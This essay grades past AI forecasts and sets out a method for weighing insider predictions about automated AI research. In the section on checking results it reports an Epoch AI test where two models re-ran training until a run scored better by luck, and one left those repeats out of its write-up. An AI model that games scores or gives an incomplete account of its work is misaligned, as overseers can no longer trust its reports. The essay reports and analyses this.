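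Most LEAP questions are still open, but the early results repeat the tournament's pattern. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. AI therefore improved less than the scores suggest, though GPT-5.2 still reached the median forecast for the end of 2030 five years early.

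The next test uses a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would need. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the forecasting round had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

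The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for reaching eight hours. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had estimated that time horizons were doubling every four to five months. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so at that pace a model would reach eight hours around the end of 2026. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply. The superforecasters, the more sceptical group in 2022, expected less of a slowdown and gave 2028.

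Panellists have begun to raise their forecasts of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

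The spring round also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that news reports could easily omit. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until several years later.

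Similar confusion led to an error in LEAP's first report, which said that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks. The experts had actually forecast that 23% of the panel would, in December 2030, choose this scenario as the closest match to reality. That forecast doesn't show how likely they thought the scenario was, just as someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the wording after readers noticed the error.

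A second dispute concerned a round, published in February 2026, about when AI would outdo superforecasters at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected to describing their views as "bullish" and said the full report differed greatly from the institute's summary. Both disputes are good reasons to read the exact question before quoting a LEAP figure.

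### Named insiders

The table scores everyone by the same rules so that individuals can be compared. A claim is right if it came true by the stated date, and late if it came true after that date but by 5 December 2026. It is wrong if the date has passed and there is no good evidence that it has come true, and open if the date is still ahead. A forecast of an amount of money is right if it was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual figure.

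| Made | Who | Claim | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI will make radiologists obsolete within five years | Wrong | Hospitals still train and employ them |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $520 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Right | On track for $650–700 billion |
| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong | AI still fails at things many people can do |
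| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Late | Coding agents became widely useful in early 2026 |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong | Not true of code in general by September 2025, or clearly so since |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | The leading AI company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | Right | About $20 billion |
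| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | Late | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Wrong (too low) | About $65 billion |
| 2025 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | AI mathematicians of world class, probably within a year | Late | By October 2026 AI had solved many problems that had defeated mathematicians |
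| 2025 | OpenAI | AI makes "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Right | AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open | |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman | AGI during President Trump's second term | Open | |

OpenAI's forecast shows how much the scoring rule favors cautious predictions. The company did not expect "more significant" discoveries until 2028 or later, so its researchers underestimated what they would achieve within a year.

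Amodei's forecast about code is the most disputed entry. He later said that it had come true inside Anthropic, but he had not limited the forecast to one company. *2025 in AI predictions* marks it false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. That seems right, because AI can type most of the lines in a program while a person still decides what the program should do and finds out why it fails. Todd judges company leaders less harshly and suggests that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. That adjustment fits Altman's and Schmidt's forecasts but not Musk's promise of a million robotaxis in 2020, which is still unmet.

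Reviews of AI forecasts seem to disagree about whether people expected too much or too little. *2025 in AI predictions* scored 12 forecasts about 2025 and found only one plainly correct, while most of the others predicted too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker with no named author, had resolved five claims by September 2026 and found one correct. Todd, however, found that almost everyone had expected too little. The results differ because the reviews scored different people. The two lists collect striking public statements, which enthusiasts are most likely to make, while Todd mainly used panels whose members had to answer whether or not they had anything exciting to say. The tracker's one correct forecast was about the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters of 2022 had given a 2.3% chance.

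### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast by insiders, is a story that describes month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI after defending Ord's hand-picked cases against Aird. The scenario's many numbers make it unusually easy to check.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as forecast, so a year of predicted change took about 18 months. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, including that agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change how programmers work. They had expected the best model to score 85% on a test of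 fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and some of their choices affected the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% rather than 65%. Their original graph of METR's time horizon also contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace on the curve their model should have produced. They reported both figures, though a strict scorer would use the first, since readers saw the published graph.

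A defender of *AI 2027* could also point out that 2027 was only the single most likely year for AGI in its forecast, and that the median was somewhat later. A prominent note about this was added in November 2025, seven months after publication, "to prevent misunderstandings". A forecaster can consistently think 2027 the most likely year and still give a better than even chance to a later date, but few readers of a story with that title would have guessed that the median was later.

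Their dates have since moved a good deal. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward the median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, after METR published evidence of a speed-up, the group expected automated AI research in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their August model had given this speed-up a chance of less than 4%. Forecasters should revise their dates when they see new evidence, but a date that moves by two years within one year is still a rough guess.

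### Good forecasters chosen afterwards

Matthews cites three members of the AI-risk community as evidence for trusting it. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made forecasts about AI in 2025. Matthews calls these forecasts "very, very accurate", except that both forecasters expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. By the rule used in the table, they were right about abilities and wrong about revenue. Matthews also cites a retrospective that found most of the predictions in Aschenbrenner's 2024 report correct, including its investment figure. The report's boldest claim, that AGI by 2027 was plausible, is still unresolved.

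Cotra and Wildeford may not have had any special knowledge. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a public survey of forecasts for 2025 in which the typical respondent had similar results. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the software-bug test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

Matthews also chose these three knowing how their forecasts had turned out. If 400 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, one or two would probably get all eight right and look perceptive. Cotra and Wildeford were certainly not guessing, but one year's forecasts can't show how much of their success was skill. Scoring their forecasts for 2026 and 2027 too would show this, as long as they stay on the list even if they do badly. LEAP could eventually identify good forecasters this way, because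 it chose its panel before anyone knew the answers.

### Sceptics

The one plainly correct forecast in *2025 in AI predictions* came from a sceptic, Gary Marcus. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up for a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. No system did. But Marcus also called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", and he was proved wrong within months.

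Ed Zitron, a widely quoted critic of the AI industry, has a much worse record. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (Luu, 2026) reviews his forecasts. By the rule used for insiders, the following three are wrong. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and claimed that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue grew by 22% at Meta, 17% at Microsoft and 15% at Google's parent company. Zitron thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired for it. Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. He also argued in 2024 that AI models would stop improving because developers could not reduce their errors any further.

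Luu started from a list of forecasts supplied by ChatGPT, which was not told to favour hits or misses, so they aren't a random sample. Luu then read the originals and removed claims that no evidence could refute or that were bound to come true. For example, Luu left out Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money. The claim came true when OpenAI raised the money, but a company that is losing money always has to do one or the other, and counting such claims would improve anyone's score. Luu didn't apply the same filter to forecasts by AI enthusiasts over the same years, so the review can't show that sceptics in general did worse than enthusiasts.

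Zitron later wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu notes that dated claims became rarer after that. Some of Zitron's admirers now argue that he was early, not wrong. Supporters of O'Neill's space colonies can make the same argument about O'Neill.

Sceptics can also be right for a while and then change their minds. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) accepted that AI was now close to top human performance, but maintained that his earlier judgment had probably been true when he made it. Because that judgment covered only the models of the time, the later result doesn't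 contradict it.

### Benchmarks and effects

Almost all the forecasts scored so far concern tests or company revenue. Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows how little we can infer about a job from a test result. He had been right about neural networks for decades, and they did become good at reading scans. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and hospitals kept hiring people to do the rest.

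Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been closer than forecasts of its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had expected AI to score 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% about four years earlier, in September 2026. Someone who had foreseen this progress in mathematics might easily have expected mass unemployment by now.

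The largest disagreement is about catastrophe, where no one's forecasts have been scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites LEAP experts who put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, while Amodei has put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25%.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Others concern the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The answers will test forecasts about AI's effects much better than any benchmark has so far.

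## How to weigh a current insider forecast

A government deciding what to prepare for can't wait until 2030 to learn which forecasters were right. When an insider community says that something important is coming, outsiders can work through six steps instead:

1. Split the claim into feasibility, timing and effects.
2. Identify the mechanism that would bring the change about.
3. Ask what insiders can see that outsiders can't.
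4. Discount for shared sources and for the speakers' interests.
5. Compare the claim with a measured trend and with outside forecasters.
6. Name an observation that would change the estimate.

One OpenAI forecast suits this treatment because it is dated. In a livestream in autumn 2025, Jakub Pachocki predicted that the company would have AI able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal and was making "strong progress" towards the second.

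### Making the claim checkable

The feasibility claim is that OpenAI can build an automated researcher that advances deep learning and AI safety under human supervision. The timing claim is March 2028. The effects claim is that each model would then help build a better one. OpenAI did not say how fast this would happen, and it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code its researchers write.

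It is much less clear what would count as a researcher. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It declared that goal met even though more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The company could judge the researcher goal just as leniently in 2028.

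An outsider therefore needs a stricter version of the claim. The probabilities below are for the claim that, by the end of March 2028, an OpenAI system can turn a research question into a useful result at least half the time, through a project of several weeks in which people supervise but don't choose its next step.

### From well-defined tasks to research

The proposed mechanism is a loop in which agents write code and run experiments, the experiments lead to better models, and those models make better agents. The work that agents can't do limits the loop's speed. If agents take over 80% of a ten-day project and work ten times as fast, the project still takes 2.8 days, and it would take two days even if they did their share instantly.

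A lot depends on whether agents that are good at well-defined tasks will also learn to choose promising questions and judge the answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this matters less than it seems. Earlier in 2026, he expected superintelligence to take at least the better part of a decade. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

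Patel's main argument comes from mathematics. Toby Ord had pointed out that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either. AI companies also need theory less than mathematicians do, because a recipe that trains a better model is valuable even if nobody understands why it works.

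The comparison is weakest in checking results. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, but the score from a training experiment varies by chance, and agents can exploit that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

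Two newer models had apparently learned about the human method in training and still didn't match it, so the models also had trouble carrying out a good idea. But this was a single task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. The test is good evidence that AI was not yet an independent researcher in October 2026, but weaker evidence about whether it will be one in March 2028.

### What insiders can see

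OpenAI can watch its own researchers hand over their work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished the job without human help:

| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

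The company's September data also bear on judgment, showing that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, agents are beginning to contribute ideas.

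Outsiders usually can't inspect the evidence behind an insider forecast, but the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

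Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers' labour would have to be to double the pace of overall AI progress. Because models also improve when companies use more computation to train them, better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding those methods, labour must speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Allowing for easy ideas running out sooner, Cotra arrives at about ten times, close to the twelve that Anthropic staff informally report. The squaring makes this result very sensitive to METR's estimate. If better methods are arriving only 1.4 times as fast, labour need only be about twice as productive.

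In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's insiders reported no significant speed-up in the laboratory's own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed between the two statements, but the October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements.

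### When a hundred opinions count as two

Many people in AI agree that automated research is close. How much this agreement is worth depends on how similar their mistakes would be. If n people give equally accurate estimates, the effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The formula comes from comparing two averages. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate, while the average of correlated ones has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of it.

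By the formula, 100 insiders with r = 0.5 count as 100/50.5, or about two, independent forecasters. Asking another hundred would add almost nothing, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Three people with r = 0.1 count as 2.5, more than the hundred insiders.

The same correction matters when turning opinions into odds. If one independent opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, two such opinions multiply the odds by 2.25. Treating all 100 insiders as independent would multiply the odds by about 4 × 10¹⁷, which would make almost any claim look certain.

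Nobody has measured r for AI insiders, but some of the overlap is visible. Patel and Cotra both rely on METR's study of Anthropic. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the essay, and Cotra thanks two other co-authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for comments. So when both essays and *AI 2027* reach the same conclusion, they are not three independent opinions.

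### Boasts and admissions

A speaker's interests also affect the likelihood ratio of a public statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies on course to meet a goal say so 90% of the time. If a company with nothing to gain would also say so 30% of the time when off course, its statement has a ratio of 3. A company with investors to reassure might say so 75% of the time when off course, which lowers the ratio to 1.2. If each company initially had a 25% chance of being on course, the first company's statement would raise that to 50%, and the second's to only 29%.

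A company's admission of a problem can be strong evidence, even if such admissions are rare. If a company would admit to a serious delay 20% of the time when there was one and 2% of the time when there wasn't, an admission is 10 times as likely when the delay is real. OpenAI's admission of a 25% success rate on one kind of coding is therefore more persuasive than its claim of "strong progress".

Pachocki's remarks about danger are harder to classify. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes the industry will slow down and wants mandatory safety rules. He is probably sincere, since a slowdown would cost OpenAI sales, but such warnings also advertise the company's products.

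AI companies can also gain by looking slow. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of its usual rate of progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which the company called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind's report of no speed-up could likewise be either a candid admission or a useful claim while lawmakers are considering a ban on self-improving AI.

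### The trend and the outside forecasters

METR's time horizons provide a trend to compare with OpenAI's date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure when the best models could succeed half the time at tasks that take people about 110 minutes. By May 2026, the record at the stricter 80% success rate was 3.1 hours. If that record keeps doubling every four to five months, it will reach between 65 and 140 hours by March 2028, or roughly one and a half to three and a half working weeks.

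OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. The odds of success on its four-to-eight-hour tasks rose 3.6-fold in seven months, and if that pace continued, the success rate would reach about 92% by March 2028. But this trend rests on only two measurements, even fewer than Moore's five. Both trends also concern tasks already defined by someone else, while the stricter version of OpenAI's claim requires the system to work out for itself what to do next.

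Outside forecasters expect much slower progress. LEAP's superforecasters did not expect even an eight-hour 80% time horizon until 2028, and its experts did not expect one until 2030. If either group is right, OpenAI will almost certainly miss the stricter version. But both groups have often underestimated AI's test scores, and their members disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, almost double the median expert's forecast.

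### Two readers and one disagreement

Two hypothetical readers of this evidence take their starting probability from older forecasts. Fewer than 40% of the shorter-range forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored came true on time, as did only three of the ten resolved AI forecasts tabulated earlier. Both readers therefore start at one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, and each multiplies those odds by their own rough likelihood ratios.

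| | Hopeful reader | Doubtful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's statement that it is making strong progress | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Rapid progress on well-defined tasks | × 4 | × 1 |
| Failure in Epoch AI's test | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Final odds | 1.68 | 0.42 |
| Probability | 63% | 30% |

The two readers disagree only about the mechanism. The hopeful reader agrees with Patel that skill at well-defined tasks will carry over to most of AI research, so rapid progress on those tasks is a strong sign that an automated researcher is coming. The doubtful reader thinks that choosing questions and judging results are separate problems, as handling rare situations was for self-driving cars. On that view, the success rates would look much the same whether or not OpenAI was going to meet its date, so the doubtful reader gives them a likelihood ratio of 1.

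People who agree about the date can disagree just as much about the effects. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree about whether AI with a fixed supply of chips and data could keep improving itself through many rounds before the gains ran out. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

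Suppose two people both think an automated researcher is 50% likely by 2028. If one thinks it would have an 80% chance of leading to a runaway loop and the other thinks 20%, their probabilities of both happening are 40% and 10%. More evidence about OpenAI's date would hardly narrow that gap.

The two readers of the OpenAI claim can agree now on what would change their minds. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test. If, by the end of 2027, a model matches at least 80% of the gain from a human method it has never seen, without inflating its score, the doubtful reader might consider that result five times as likely if OpenAI is on course as if it is not. That would raise the doubtful reader's estimate from 30% to 68%. If the best model still achieves less than a third of the gain, the hopeful reader should lower their estimate.

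For the effects claim, they could watch Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year. If AI is speeding up its own development, scores should start to rise faster at several companies, by more than faster growth in computation can explain.

### Too few precedents and too much choice

The most serious objection to this procedure is that the starting probability depends on which precedents a reader picks. Someone who compares automated research with self-driving cars might start at 10%. Someone who compares it with mathematics, where AI succeeded decades earlier than most researchers expected, might start at 60%. Using the hopeful reader's likelihood ratios, they would end at 27% and 83% respectively. There are too few close precedents to show which starting probability is better, and a reader who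 wants a particular answer can easily find a precedent for it.

Writing down the precedents and ratios before looking at the result makes this kind of cheating harder but doesn't remove the uncertainty. It is better to do the calculation with both precedents and see whether the decision changes. If a government would pay for outside inspection of AI companies at a 20% chance, it doesn't have to choose between 27% and 83%, because both are above 20%. If it would act only above 50%, its decision depends on which precedent it uses, and it should look for better evidence before relying on either number.

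An official who states no probability and does nothing has in effect judged the chance to be low, without letting anyone see why. Still, the procedure is better for finding disagreements than for settling them, and 63% means no more than "somewhat more likely than not".

### Why not simply defer to insiders?

Others would object that all this discounting throws away the best evidence. Domain experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI in the 2022 tournament, and insiders now work with unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May that the vast majority of people he met at leading laboratories now coded entirely through AI (*Automating AI Research*, Import AI, 2026). Outsiders may not have noticed, and one reader told Patel that he used AI at work every day and that "this is not what I am seeing at all" (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*,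 2026). Patel granted that current models lack learning abilities that many jobs require, so both the reader and Clark may be describing their own workplaces correctly.

The correlation formula can also give too little weight to insiders' agreement. If a hundred engineers agree because they all read the same accurate thermometer, they count as only a few opinions, but the reading is excellent evidence. METR's staff saw much of what Anthropic later redacted and still concluded that research there had sped up. An outsider who ignores that conclusion because the evidence is secret is making the same mistake as someone who assumed in 1941 that nuclear physicists were silent because they had nothing to report.

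These are good reasons to defer to insiders about what they have measured, such as which tasks their agents complete, but weaker reasons to defer to them about how long the remaining problems will take to solve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that even if agents acquire creativity and judgment, other bottlenecks may appear that nobody has noticed, even inside the laboratories, because those bottlenecks aren't yet holding anything up.

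Insiders also disagree with each other, so an outsider who wants to defer to them still has to compare their arguments. Erdil works at a leading laboratory and Kokotajlo used to work at another, and their estimates of the chance of runaway progress differ by a factor of at least two and a half.
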